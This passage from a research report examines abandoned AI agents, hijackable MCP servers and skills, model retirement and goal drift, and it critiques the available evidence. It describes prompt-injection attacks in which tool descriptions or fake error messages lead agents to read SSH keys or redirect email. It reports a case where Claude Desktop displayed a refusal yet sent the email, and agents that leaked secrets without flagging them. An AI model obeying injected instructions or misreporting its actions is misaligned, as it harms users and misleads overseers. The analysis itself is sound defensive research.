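Gu, Pu and colleagues studied the apps that Hugging Face hosts. These apps run a model behind a web page, and other programs can often call them directly. Each app's web address is made from its name, with the slash replaced by a hyphen, so an app called alice/photo-editor is at alice-photo-editor.hf.space. But account names may contain hyphens too, so an app called alice-photo/editor would have the same address. If Alice deletes her app, a stranger can register the account alice-photo and claim the address. Blocking the names of deleted accounts wouldn't prevent this, because Alice still has her account.

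Of 938,602 apps, 438,967 had names that would let a stranger claim their addresses if the apps were deleted. The team counted 5,069 deletions in 30 days of monitoring. A claimed address is useful only if something still calls it. The team used a search engine for website code and found 152 websites that displayed one of these apps in their pages. Nine of them still pointed to a deleted app whose address a stranger could claim.

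The drop from 439,000 names to nine websites shows most clearly in these studies that a count of claimable names is a poor measure of harm. Nine is a minimum, because the search engine misses many sites and can't detect programs that call an app without displaying it, which is how an agent would normally use one.

The study also describes a danger to a name's new holder. Hugging Face issued access tokens for private apps that stayed valid for 24 hours, even after the app and its account were deleted. An attacker could register a name that a company was likely to want, create a private app, save a token for it, and delete everything. If the company took the name and created an app with the same name within a day, the old token would give the attacker access to it. The attacker could repeat this every day at almost no cost. Guessing the names was feasible because about half of the organisations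 on Hugging Face used the same name on GitHub.

### What a hijacked tool can do that a web page cannot

A browser isolates web pages from the rest of the computer. Someone who hijacks a company's old subdomain may be able to steal cookies, but the page can't open the visitor's documents or send email from their account. To gain more access, the hijacker usually has to persuade the visitor to type in a password or run a download.

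An attacker who controls a tool may not need to persuade the agent to do anything. Many MCP servers run as programs on the user's own computer, with the user's permissions. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) explains that a skill's scripts can also run with the agent's privileges. Whoever controls the next version of such a server or script can run code on every machine that installs it.

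A tool's description can also be dangerous, because a model reads it when deciding which tool to use and may follow instructions hidden there. Li and Gao built a tool that added two numbers. Its description included an instruction to first read the user's private SSH key, a file used to log in to other machines, and pass the contents along with the numbers. The tool itself had no access to the file, but the model followed the instruction by having the application read it, and the application sent the contents to the tool's server.

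Li and Gao tried several attacks of this kind on the four applications. Attacks on an application's built-in functions, such as reading files, worked in 42 of 50 runs. Attacks that put the instruction in a false error message instead of the description worked in 48 of 50. The error messages were also harder for users to notice, because the applications didn't display them.

A hijacked tool can cause harm without being called. The model reads the descriptions of all connected tools together, so one description can change how it uses another tool. In one test, the description of the adding tool gave a false address for outgoing email. When the user asked the model to email a friend, it sent the message to the false address through a different, legitimate tool. The attack worked in most combinations of application and model. Claude Desktop sometimes blocked the email, but in other cases it displayed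 a refusal and sent the email anyway.

Li and Gao ran each combination only five times, to test whether the attacks were possible, not how often they succeed. They also used models from mid-2025, and current ones may resist better. By default, the applications asked the user to confirm each call, though users could turn this off. An agent scheduled to run at night has nobody to ask, so its owner has to decide in advance what it may do. Remote servers are less dangerous than local ones, because a hijacker can use them to send the agent text but can't directly run code on the user's computer.

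### No confirmed takeovers in the wild

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly confirmed that a criminal has taken over an abandoned MCP server, skill or model name. The security company SafeDep, cited in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, ranks the hijacking of skill repositories among the main threats, but bases this on similar past attacks on npm and PyPI.

Criminals have also attacked agents' tools without taking over abandoned ones. *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes servers that posed as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges. On Windows, they started a data-stealing program before the agent had called a tool. The attackers impersonated other products under new names, so they didn't need an abandoned one. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) describes an attack on an MCP server that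 the German web host Mittwald owned and was actively running. The attacker used a flaw in the server to read customers' session tokens and compromised 56 of their projects.

A tool's original author can also turn malicious. In September 2025, the developer of postmark-mcp, an npm package that let agents send email, released a version that secretly copied every message to an outside address. The result for users is much the same as a hijack, but the remedies differ. A registry that checks for expired domains or blocks released names would have stopped none of these three attacks, because no name had changed owners.

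The lack of confirmed takeovers is only weak evidence that none have happened. Li and Gao took a snapshot, as did Holzbauer and colleagues, but nobody has followed abandoned tools for years as Frieß and colleagues followed cloud-hosted names. Security scanners would also not reliably pick out a hijacked skill. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on the same 27,111 skills. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but only 33 were flagged by all five. A hijacked skill could easily be among the thousands of flagged skills that nobody has time to read.

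Attackers may also have had little to gain so far. Most of the hijackable skills had a few dozen downloads, and an attacker can publish a convincing fake without waiting for a good name to become free. That could change as popular tools age and their authors stop maintaining them. An easy way to check for takeovers would be to look up the 516 links on Li and Gao's list again and see which accounts have new holders and what code they now publish.

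## How many agents keep their access after people stop using them?

Nobody has measured how many unused agents keep their access across organisations in general. The best figures come from customers of one security company, Arrakis. Among those customers, 76% of enabled agents had not run for 60 days but still had their credentials and connections. This may overstate the problem, because some of those agents were only idle between jobs and Arrakis has a commercial interest in the problem. But even a much lower share would mean that many unused agents keep their access.

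### The Arrakis figures

Arrakis analysed thousands of agents in its customers' live systems over 12 weeks and found that 76% were dormant, meaning they were still enabled but had no recorded run in the last 60 days. It announced the results on 21 October 2026 in a press release, Hackread's *Arrakis Security Report Finds 76% of AI Agents Are Dormant* (2026), and Pogorelec gives the details.

| Finding | Share | Counted among |
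|---|---|---|
| No run for 60 days | 76% | Enabled agents |
| No run for 180 days | 44% | Enabled agents |
| Outsiders can start it through an unsigned webhook | About 25% | Dormant agents |
| At least one unsecured trigger of any kind | 22.9% | All agents examined |
| Keys or tokens in its configuration that never expire | 19% | All agents examined |
| At least one connection to a "sensitive" service | 70% | All agents examined |

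If outsiders could start 25% of the dormant agents, almost one in five enabled agents was both unused and open to a stranger's request. The 25% includes both agents that a stranger can only start and agents that a stranger can also influence. A stranger who triggers a weekly report gains little if the report goes to its usual readers. The danger is much greater if the agent takes text or instructions from the request, because the stranger can then influence what it does with its stored access.

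The 19% figure understates how many agents have lasting access. A token that expires after an hour can still provide lasting access if the platform renews it automatically, as Anthropic's vaults can. The 70% figure is less alarming than it looks because Arrakis's sensitive category includes AI services and marketing platforms as well as cloud storage. Every agent uses a language model, so a connection to an AI service is little evidence of risk.

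It also matters how many customers these figures come from. *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) describes data from another security company, Nudge Security. Among its customers with at least one agent, the median organisation had seven, and 44% had more than ten. To reach thousands of agents, Arrakis would need either hundreds of customers like these or a few with very large numbers of agents. If it had only a few, the 76% may mostly describe their habits.

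### Idle agents and orphaned agents

Someone may still be looking after an idle agent. Pogorelec notes that some agents run weekly, monthly or quarterly. A quarterly agent has been idle for more than 60 days during about the last third of each cycle.

Quarterly schedules probably don't explain most of the dormant agents, though. They can't explain the 44% that had been idle for 180 days. The other 32% had last run between 60 and 180 days earlier. Even if the 56% of agents that had run within 180 days were all quarterly, and their run dates were spread evenly, about 19% of all agents would be past the 60-day mark at any moment, well short of 32%. But the run dates may be uneven, because many quarterly jobs run just after a quarter ends. In late September, nearly all of those agents would be past the 60-day mark. A company might also want to keep an agent for annual accounts or emergencies,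 even if it sits unused for a year.

Agents that never ran also complicate the count. Somebody may build an agent, lose interest and leave it enabled. It has no last run from which to measure inactivity, so the total depends on whether Arrakis counted such agents as dormant.

Conversely, Arrakis's test would miss agents that are orphaned but not dormant, such as the Friday compliance scan from the earlier example. The share of orphaned agents could therefore be higher or lower than 76%.

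### What 418 security professionals reported

In January 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that promotes security practices, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online. In the previous year, 82% had discovered agents they hadn't known about, and 41% had done so more than once. Yet 68% said they were highly confident in their visibility into their organisation's agents.

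The press release treats confidence in visibility and the discovery of unknown agents as a contradiction. At least half of the respondents must have reported both, because the two shares add up to 150%. But a team with good visibility would be expected to find unknown agents, and a team that never looks might feel just as confident because it finds none. The headline also overstates the result by saying that 82% of enterprises have unknown agents, because the agents these security teams found are no longer unknown.

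The answers about how organisations manage their agents are more useful. Most come from the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026). The share of organisations with a process for creating agents comes from Simko's *Autonomous, But Not Controlled* (2026), an article from Token Security, which sponsored the survey.

| Practice | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Reviews of agents' permissions | 68% |
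| Clear documentation of each agent's purpose | 59% |
| A defined process for creating agents or bringing them in | 52% |
| A formal process for decommissioning agents | 21% |
| High confidence that they fully retire agents | 19% |

The gap between 52% and 21% is better evidence than either number alone, because the same people answered both questions and a general tendency to exaggerate good practice would probably have raised both figures. Organisations seem to give more attention to starting agents than to decommissioning them.

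These survey answers don't measure how many unused agents still have access. A small firm with three agents can delete one by hand without a formal process, and staff at a large company may ignore its process. The 19% figure measures respondents' confidence, which the survey didn't check against any system.

Token Security paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire, although the alliance's analysts interpreted the answers. Simko's article ends by recommending the company's product, which finds unknown agents and can act when an agent is no longer needed. The sponsor therefore had an interest in the choice of questions, though this doesn't make the answers false. The 418 respondents chose to answer an online survey, so the margin of error for a random sample of that size, about five percentage points at most, doesn't apply.

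The Cloud Security Alliance's *79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks Via Non-Human Identities* (2026) reports a similar result from an earlier survey, in which 78% of organisations had no formally adopted policy for creating or removing AI identities (the accounts and credentials that AI systems use). The survey drew 383 responses in August and September 2025. Oasis Security, another identity-security company, paid for it and helped write the questions. The agreement between the two surveys adds only limited support, because both used the same method and were sponsored by identity-security companies.

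### What a sound measurement would need

Researchers would have to start with a random sample of organisations and a full list of each one's agents, including those the security team didn't know about. For each agent, they would record how often it was supposed to run and call it dormant only after it had missed, say, two runs. They would then look for somebody who accepts responsibility for the agent, and call it orphaned if nobody did, whether or not it was still running.

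They would also need to test whether the stored credentials still work. An agent's configuration may contain a key that another service has revoked, which makes the agent look more dangerous than it is. They should report a figure for each organisation as well as a total, so that one company with a thousand abandoned experiments doesn't dominate the results.

A single count can't show how quickly people stop using agents, because old ones accumulate. Suppose a company creates ten agents a month, uses each for three months and never deletes any. After three years it has 360 agents, of which 330 are idle. A share like Arrakis's 76% could therefore come from ordinary use if nobody deletes old agents. To measure disuse and deletion separately, researchers could follow all the agents created in one month for a year or two and record when each last ran and when it lost its access.

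### Why people leave agents behind

Individual employees can now create agents without asking anyone. According to Markovic, the agents in Nudge Security's data ran on 15 platforms, including project trackers and automation services. More than half of the organisations with agents had them on at least two platforms, each with its own administration page and permission rules. In the alliance's January survey, unknown agents turned up most often in internal automation or scripting environments (51%) and on language-model platforms (47%). These findings are good evidence that staff create agents outside central control. Nobody seems to have compared how often staff and IT departments abandon the agents they create.

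Many of these agents also use their creator's access. Some platforms give an agent its own account, but often the agent uses its creator's API key or OAuth grant, the permission an employee gives by clicking "allow". An agent built by a sales manager can then reach whatever the manager can reach. The company's identity system has no new account to manage, and the logs show the manager's name. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that most organisations had difficulty telling agents' actions from people's in their records.

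Borrowed access makes an abandoned agent hard to notice, but it doesn't explain as well why somebody abandoned it. The access can also outlast the reason for granting it. Nudge Security warns that an agent may keep the same access when its creator changes roles, and that OAuth grants often remain long after an employee stops using a tool. If the creator leaves the company, closing their account may stop the agent, but a shared connection or a separate key would presumably keep working.

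There is some evidence that unclear ownership is one reason agents keep their access. In the Oasis survey, 51% of organisations named a lack of clear ownership or accountability among their most significant problems. Arrakis's chief executive also blames missing owners for the dormant agents, but this is his explanation, not a measurement. Arrakis could test it by comparing how long agents with and without a named owner stay enabled after their last run.

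People may leave unused agents in place because they cost nothing while idle. An idle server usually appears on a monthly bill, so somebody eventually asks what it is for. Providers generally charge for an agent's use of a language model only when it runs, so an unused agent may never prompt that question. This could be an important cause, but none of the surveys or customer data tests it. Comparing platforms that charge a monthly fee per agent with those that charge only for use would help test it.

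### Old accounts and leaked keys

Companies had trouble withdrawing unused access long before they had agents. An earlier edition of *State of Cloud Security*, a report by the cloud monitoring company Datadog, covers IAM users, which are accounts that people and programs use to log in to Amazon's cloud. It found that 60% of these users had an active access key more than a year old. More than half of that group had credentials that nobody had used for over 90 days, so at least 30% of all IAM users had both problems.

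That 30% is the closest older equivalent to the 76% for agents, but the two aren't directly comparable because Datadog's figure leaves out unused accounts with newer keys and uses a longer idle period. It does show that the pattern Arrakis found isn't new or peculiar to AI.

The share of accounts with old keys has been slow to change. Datadog (2025) found that 59% of Amazon accounts had a key over a year old. The share had fallen from 62% to 55% for Google's equivalent accounts, and from 46% to 40% for applications on Microsoft's identity service. An old key may still be in daily use, so these figures measure how long keys last rather than how many keys people have abandoned.

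Many leaked keys also remain valid for years. GitGuardian (2026), a company that scans code for exposed passwords and keys, found that owners had still not revoked 64% of the valid secrets it detected in 2022. Its figures for later years are 66% for secrets found in 2023, 70% for 2024 and 77% for 2025. If each year's secrets follow the same course, owners revoke about a quarter within roughly a year and another 2 to 7% in each year after that. A key that is still valid after the first year will probably stay valid for much longer.

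These percentages cover only secrets that GitGuardian could test. For about 46% of critical secrets, the service that issued them offers no way to check whether they still work.

GitGuardian says teams leave leaked keys active because they fear an outage. If nobody knows which programs use a key, revoking it might break something important, while leaving it active causes no immediate problem. GitGuardian also blames a lack of clear procedures for dealing with leaks. Both explanations would apply to agents. A security team that finds an agent idle for 80 days can't tell from that alone whether it is abandoned or due to run next week, so it has a reason to leave the agent enabled. A leaked key should be easier to deal with, because the public exposure gives its owner a reason to act. Since most owners still don't revoke leaked keys, prompt action on private, idle agents seems unlikely.

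### Does the scan of MCP servers measure abandonment?

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) measures the exposure of MCP servers on the public internet, not how many keep their access after people stop using them. Padilla searched for servers in July 2026 using 11 sources, such as package registries, certificate records and internet-wide scans. The scanner confirmed each server by connecting to it as an AI application would. It confirmed 640 servers over four rounds, and Padilla tested 414 of them for security flaws.

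Of the servers tested, 91.8% didn't use OAuth, a standard way for a service to check who is calling and what they may do, though some of these required a fixed token or an API key instead. In the third round, 106 of the 464 confirmed servers (23%) offered tools without requiring any credential. Across the 640 servers, Padilla counted 687 tools that could run system commands and had no access control. Those servers are dangerous, but they aren't necessarily abandoned, because their operators may be using them every day.

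Of the 464 servers the scan confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) no longer responded as MCP servers on 24 July. Padilla suggests that many were temporary, such as test versions that developers put online for a few hours, or programs on laptops that had gone offline. These disappearances are not evidence of abandonment, in which a server stays online for years without an owner. Some of the 193 may also have come back the next day, since the study measured absence in one round, not permanent closure.

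Some agents may still be calling the vanished servers, as the customer's agent did in the earlier example of a vendor that closed. Padilla didn't count these agents or check whether a stranger could claim the servers' addresses.

The servers with the most serious risks were more likely to remain. Of the 41 that the scanner rated critical on 21 July, nine (22%) were gone three days later. Padilla thinks the rest probably support regular work, but neglected servers would also have stayed online. The study mentions, without giving a number, that some maintainers had abandoned their code while the server stayed online. To measure abandonment, somebody would have to contact the operators of the remaining servers and find out who is still responsible for them.

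### Breaches through forgotten agents

As of early December 2026, no publicly documented breach appears to have begun with a forgotten agent. The closest case is the 2025 attack on Drift, an AI chat tool owned by Salesloft. According to Markovic, attackers stole OAuth tokens that customers had granted to Drift and used them to take data from hundreds of companies' accounts at Salesforce, which stores customer records.

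The attack shows how much a stranger can do with an AI tool's access to other systems. It doesn't show the danger of forgetting a tool, because Drift was a working product and many of its customers may have been using it normally. Any companies that had stopped using Drift would have lost data through an abandoned tool, so the case would be much more relevant here if investigators reported how many of the stolen tokens belonged to them.

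In the January survey, 65% of respondents reported an incident involving an AI agent in the past year, and 61% of those respondents reported that data had been exposed or mishandled. The published results don't separate incidents involving abandoned agents from mistakes by agents in regular use, so they can't be used to estimate the harm from retiring agents poorly.

The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that forgotten agents are safe. If an agent acts under an employee's name, investigators may record the incident as a stolen employee account. To trace it to a forgotten agent, they would have to establish which program used the credential and whether anyone still wanted it. Companies rarely have a reason to publish such details. The evidence that people leave agents with access is much stronger than the evidence that attackers use those agents.

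## What changes around an agent that nobody maintains?

An agent's behaviour can change even if nobody edits the agent. Operators may alter or move its tools, a provider may withdraw its model, or the company may adopt a policy that contradicts the agent's instructions. The agent's own memory and the text it has accumulated also affect what it does next.

Changes in an agent's surroundings are well documented. Over half of the MCP servers with several registered versions changed something they advertised, and major providers now withdraw many models 12 to 18 months after release. The evidence on drift within the agent itself comes from experiments that lasted a few weeks at most, and none of them studied a truly unattended agent.

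An idle agent is exposed mainly to outside drift, because it has to run to add to its own memory. An orphaned agent that still runs, like the Friday compliance scan, is exposed to both outside drift and changes in its own memory.

### A census of the MCP registry

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examines every entry in the public MCP registry, collected in August 2026. The registry had 21,643 servers, with 72,606 version records going back to September 2025. For the 8,900 servers with more than one version, Kraishan compared each version's description, software packages and web addresses with those of the next version.

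| Change between versions | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Any change to description, packages or addresses | 4,547 | 51.1% |
| At least one silent change | About 3,600 | 40.6% |
| Description rewritten | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Package added | 991 | 11.1% |
| Package removed | 840 | 9.4% |
| Web address moved to another host | 370 | 4.2% |

A change is silent if a server's description or destination changes while its identifiers stay the same. Of the servers with more than one version, 40.6% had a silent change. This is a poor estimate of how many became riskier, because about nine in ten of the servers with a silent change had a new description, which may mean only that somebody corrected a spelling mistake. When the 12,743 servers with only one version are included, 21% of the registry's servers changed silently and 1.7% moved to a different host.

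Half of the servers that changed did so on the day they were first published. Kraishan concludes that a user's review of a server at installation may be out of date by that evening. But many of these early changes may be publishers fixing a first attempt, which would make them weak evidence about an agent left alone for a year. The registry was eleven months old, so nobody yet knows how often servers change in their second year.

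The census also found 2,548 servers whose listed GitHub repository no longer resolved, or 15% of those that listed one. Some of these servers may still work, because a hosted server can run without public code. Kraishan didn't test how many could be hijacked.

### Why the registry can't show changes to tools

The registry has no field for tools. An agent receives the tools and their descriptions from the server when it connects, so an operator can add a tool that deletes orders, or rewrite the descriptions that the model reads, without publishing a new version. Kraishan extracted 69,027 tool declarations from the servers' source code, but only as they stood in August 2026, with no earlier set for comparison.

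A move to another host was the closest thing to a takeover that the census could detect, but it may be an ordinary migration. A developer might launch a server on a cloud company's free address and later move it to their own domain, or the business might change its name or hosting company. Kraishan thinks most of the 370 moves were routine but didn't investigate them individually. The registry entry would look the same if somebody had taken over the publisher's account and pointed the name to their own server.

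The effect on an existing agent depends on whether it saved the server's name or its web address. If its software looks up the name in the registry again, it will start calling the new host without any notice from the protocol. If it saved the address, as agents on Anthropic's service do, it will keep calling the old host, so even an honest migration can leave behind a dangerous reference to that host.

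### Silent drift and severe security findings

Kraishan also scanned the code of 14,353 servers for security weaknesses. Among the 6,699 that had several versions, the odds of a severe finding were 2.96 times as high for servers with silent drift as for those without it (95% confidence interval 2.56 to 3.42). Most of the severe findings involved servers that seemed to accept network requests without proper access control.

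Odds compare how many servers have a finding with how many don't. Suppose 10 of every 100 servers without silent drift have a severe finding, so the odds are 10 to 90. Multiplying those odds by 2.96 gives about 25 to 75, or 25 of every 100 servers with silent drift. In this example, servers with silent drift are about two and a half times as likely to have a severe finding, even though their odds are almost three times as high.

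Many of the scanner's findings were false alarms. One person checked 294 by hand and judged 165 real, a precision of 0.56. Nobody repeated the check, so we don't know how often a second person would have disagreed. This figure somewhat understates the precision for severe findings, because the sample gave equal weight to common and rare types. The precision was 0.71 for the most common severe type, and Kraishan's corrected estimate implies that about two thirds of the servers flagged as severe had a real problem.

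Code size is a more serious difficulty because, in a separate analysis, servers with more code files were much more likely to have a severe finding. This is partly because a scanner has more chances to find something in a large program. Large programs may also change more often. The 2.96 isn't adjusted for size or age, so some of the association could come from those differences. Kraishan suggests that careless development causes both drift and weaknesses. That is plausible, but the data can't establish it, and they aren't evidence that drift itself makes a server insecure.

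### When a provider retires the model

A hosted model has an end date that the agent's owner doesn't control. Providers' current policies differ on how much warning owners get and what happens after that date.

| Provider | Minimum notice | A call to the old model after retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Fails with a "not found" error |
| OpenAI | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised ones, possibly two weeks for previews | Fails on the standard service |
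| Microsoft | 60 days for generally available models, 30 for previews | Fails or goes to a newer model, depending on the deployment |
| xAI | 60 days in a recent case | Goes to a newer model under the old name |

These promises have exceptions. OpenAI may act faster for safety or compliance reasons. It gave users of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months' notice in October 2026. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* tells customers who use Claude through a cloud platform to check the dates themselves instead of relying on an email. An email is also of little use if it goes to someone who has left the company.

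Judging by the dates in their names, Claude Opus 4.1 was available for about 12 months and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for about 14. OpenAI's GPT-5 is due to be retired on 11 December 2026, after 16 months, and Microsoft normally retires a generally available model 18 months after launch. An agent built on a new model will therefore probably lose access to it during its second year of operation, and one built on an older model will lose access sooner.

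If calls to the model fail, an orphaned agent stops working unless its developer set up a substitute, but it hasn't been properly shut down. The schedule may keep starting runs that fail, and the agent's credentials for other services remain valid. Somebody who later repairs the agent by entering a new model name would also restore all its old access.

On other services, the agent keeps running with a different model. In May 2026, xAI retired several models but kept their names working. According to xAI's *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026*, most calls to those names now go to Grok 4.3, at that model's price. Calls to some older reasoning models use Grok 4.3's "low" reasoning setting, and calls to Grok 3 use no reasoning. Databricks, a company that hosts data and AI models, began sending calls for Gemini 3.6 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash in November 2026.

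A provider can also replace a model without retiring it if users reach the model through an alias, a name that the provider can point to a different model. Google Cloud offers aliases that automatically move to the latest stable version, and OpenAI updated the model behind its "chat-latest" name in October 2026. But not every undated name is such an alias. The undated names for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stop working at the same time as the dated versions.

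Microsoft's cloud lets customers with standard deployments choose to upgrade when a new default model version appears, upgrade only when the old version expires, or never upgrade, in which case the deployment stops working when the old version expires. When two versions of GPT-4o retired on 31 March 2026, Microsoft moved standard deployments with automatic upgrades to GPT-5.1.

Even if the newer model is better at the job, as it may well be, the switch is risky because nobody checks whether it handles the old instructions, tools and error messages the same way. OpenAI advises customers to compare the two models on representative requests before switching, but an agent without an owner can't arrange that comparison itself.

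Providers also withdraw other parts of an agent. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the end date for Agent Builder, its visual tool for creating agents, and for reusable prompts stored on its platform. An agent that fetches its instructions from one of these prompts could lose them while its model is still available.

### Experiments on goal drift

Goal drift is a gradual departure from the goal an agent was given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested for it in agents that managed a simulated investment fund and were told either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions. Over 30 simulated quarters, each agent then received news reports and emails that put pressure on it to pursue the opposite goal, though none contained an order to switch.

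The drift score measured how far the share of the budget that went to suitable stocks fell below its level in a run without pressure. A fall from 80% to 60%, for example, gave a score of 0.2. With a plain instruction to maximise profit, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. A more forceful instruction to ignore the other goal reduced drift considerably. The best agent then kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments that models process), but every model drifted to some extent.

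Newer models drifted much less. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the 30-step test and found almost no drift in any model except the older GPT-4o mini. They then let GPT-4o mini run the fund for 30 steps and drift, and had other models take over with its full history for the next ten. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Some others recognised the right goal but didn't fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across the researchers' tests.

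This result connects model retirement with drift within the agent. If a provider replaces an agent's model and the agent keeps its history, even a good new model may copy the old one's mistakes. The evidence is narrow, though, because all the takeovers in that test started from a single GPT-4o mini run.

### Experiments on memory

*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether ordinary memories make an agent less safe even without an attacker. The researchers ran an email agent on the mailbox of an employee of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Counting mistakes over time wasn't enough to answer the question, because the agent's violations kept adding up even when it had no memory. The researchers attribute that part of the apparent drift to a change outside the agent, saying the emails became more sensitive as the company approached collapse.

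To isolate the effect of memory, researchers saved copies of an office assistant's memory at intervals and asked the assistant the same 40 questions each time. They counted a violation, such as leaking a patient's details, only if the assistant committed it with memory but not without, and used something it had remembered. Two of the tests, one set in a medical practice and the other in a university office, each used about 4,000 invented interactions.

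The violation rate rose to between 30% and 50% with memory systems that searched widely through old material, but mostly stayed between 10% and 20% with a system that used only recent material. The researchers chose questions that had caused trouble in a pilot, so these aren't everyday error rates. Randomly chosen questions showed the same upward trend at lower rates.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested agents that work directly on a developer's computer. As they added routine notes to the agents' memory, up to 20,000 tokens, the agents exposed passwords and keys more often in all seven combinations of model and software. None of the agents flagged the problem. They used only 20 test tasks, so the exact rates are uncertain.

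Stored preferences can also affect unrelated work. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models memories of a user's traits, such as impatience or concern about costs, then set tasks where those traits shouldn't matter. The models chose worse settings for their tools in 38% to 83% of cases, compared with 5% to 12% when the memories were neutral. The researchers had refined the 105 scenarios to provoke this fault, so it is probably less common in ordinary use.

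An agent's instructions can change during a long task even if it has no stored memories. When the accumulated text gets too long, the agent's software may replace it with a summary. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, warns that such a summary can silently drop a rule the agent was supposed to follow.

### Were any of these agents unattended?

None of these experiments studied an agent that its owner had abandoned. The memory tests replayed months of work from stored records, and the investment tests simulated years of trading. Both kept the tools the same throughout, so they isolated drift within the agent but left out most of what would change around a real one.

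*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a Claude agent that ran an office vending business for three weeks. Customers repeatedly persuaded it to cut prices and give away stock. It also bought a live fish, and the business went broke. The agent had plenty of human contact, so the case shows how persistent customers can move an agent away from its goal. The same could happen to an orphaned support agent.

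*Springdrift* (2026) reports on one agent that was deployed for 23 days and operated on 19 of them. The project was designed around supervision and detailed logs, and the paper describes its evidence as limited in the conclusion.

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) left groups of ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days. The agents governed themselves, but the researchers recorded every action. In one group, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agents committed no crimes and all ten survived. A group running on Grok 4.1 Fast died out within four days.

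The differences were visible within the first week, which Akkil and colleagues take as a sign that early monitoring could predict later trouble. But much of the contrast is between different models, rather than changes in the same agent over time. The Gemini agents, for instance, committed crimes at an almost constant rate. The published figures also come from only one representative run per group.

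Agents can break down during long runs instead of declining steadily. *The Horizon Gap* describes Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business in which runs exceeded 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs where it got stuck in a loop of failures and rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear link to how full the model's context window was. An owner therefore can't rule out trouble just because the agent has worked well so far.

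*Agent Drift* (2026) gives the most alarming figure, a 42% fall in task success, but this is a projection from a simulation, not a measurement of agents in use.

### A support agent after a year

This case is invented, except for the model change, which happened to Microsoft's customers. In December 2025 a furniture shop sets up an agent to answer customers' emails. It runs on the August 2024 version of GPT-4o on Microsoft's cloud, set to upgrade when that version expires. The agent looks up orders through a vendor's MCP server, can refund up to €200 and keeps notes on past cases. Its instructions allow refunds for 30 days after delivery. The employee who built it leaves in January, and nobody takes it over.

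On 31 March Microsoft replaces the model with GPT-5.1. The agent keeps working, and its notes include several late refunds that the old model granted to customers who kept complaining. The new model might treat those refunds as the shop's normal practice. GPT-5.1 resisted this kind of influence best in Menon and colleagues' tests, but nobody at the shop checks whether it resists it here.

In June the shop shortens its refund period to 14 days and updates its website. The agent's instructions still give the period as 30 days, so it refunds a customer on day 20. A more capable model wouldn't help, because the agent is following its instructions correctly. Giving the agent access to the website might not be enough either. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) describes agents that act on an old version of a fact even when the update is in the text they are given.

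In September the vendor moves its MCP server to a new domain and updates the registry. The agent still has the old address, so its order lookups begin to fail. It might tell customers to wait for a colleague who is no longer there, or it might accept their word about when they bought something. If the vendor later lets the old domain lapse and a stranger registers it, the lookups could start working again, but the stranger would decide which orders they return.

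By December the agent is paying refunds under an abandoned policy, possibly without checking the orders. The payment service accepts them because the token is valid and the amounts are below €200. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* classifies this kind of problem as a failure of authorisation over time, in which a permission remains available after the conditions for granting it have changed.

If the employee had chosen the setting that never upgrades, the agent would have stopped on 31 March, before the policy changed or the server moved, but its payment token would still have worked.

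## Which design rules kept orphans from building up?

Orphans stayed rare where permissions expired unless somebody renewed them, and where systems checked who controlled a name each time they used it. They built up where systems checked only once. Most of the evidence compares systems that differ in more than their rules. The best before-and-after evidence comes from domain registrars, after researchers told them that the way they deleted expired domains was exposing other people's domains to hijackers.

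None of these rules needs the former owner's help. That matters because the former owner has usually stopped paying attention, or has left.

### Links that outlast a domain's owner

Many systems let people verify their identity by showing that they control a domain. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* examines what happens when the domain later lapses or passes to someone else. It calls a link a zombie if the system still treats it as valid after the period of ownership in which it was created has ended.

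The study covered three systems. The Ethereum Name Service (ENS) links names to cryptocurrency wallets, so people can send money to example.com instead of a long string of characters. Maven Central, a public registry of Java packages, lets whoever proves control of example.com publish under the namespace com.example. Web certificates tie a domain to a cryptographic key.

| System | When it checks control of the domain | What ends a link | Zombies |
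|---|---|---|---|
| ENS, on-chain method | Once | Only a newer link for the same domain | 24% |
| Maven Central | Once | Nothing | 15% |
| Web certificates for new domains | When it issues each certificate | Expiry, usually after 90 days, or revocation | 2.7% |
| ENS, "gasless" method | At every use | The loss of the domain or its DNS record | None, by design |

With the on-chain method, ENS writes the link to the Ethereum blockchain after a single check. The link has no end date, and nobody can revoke it. A new holder of the domain can overwrite the link with one of their own, but none had done so. ENS once had a way to cancel a link by proving that the domain's record no longer existed. Its developers removed that feature in 2022, before anybody had used it. (The paper variously counts 423, 425 and 456 zombies among 1,882 links, so the share is between 22% and 24%.)

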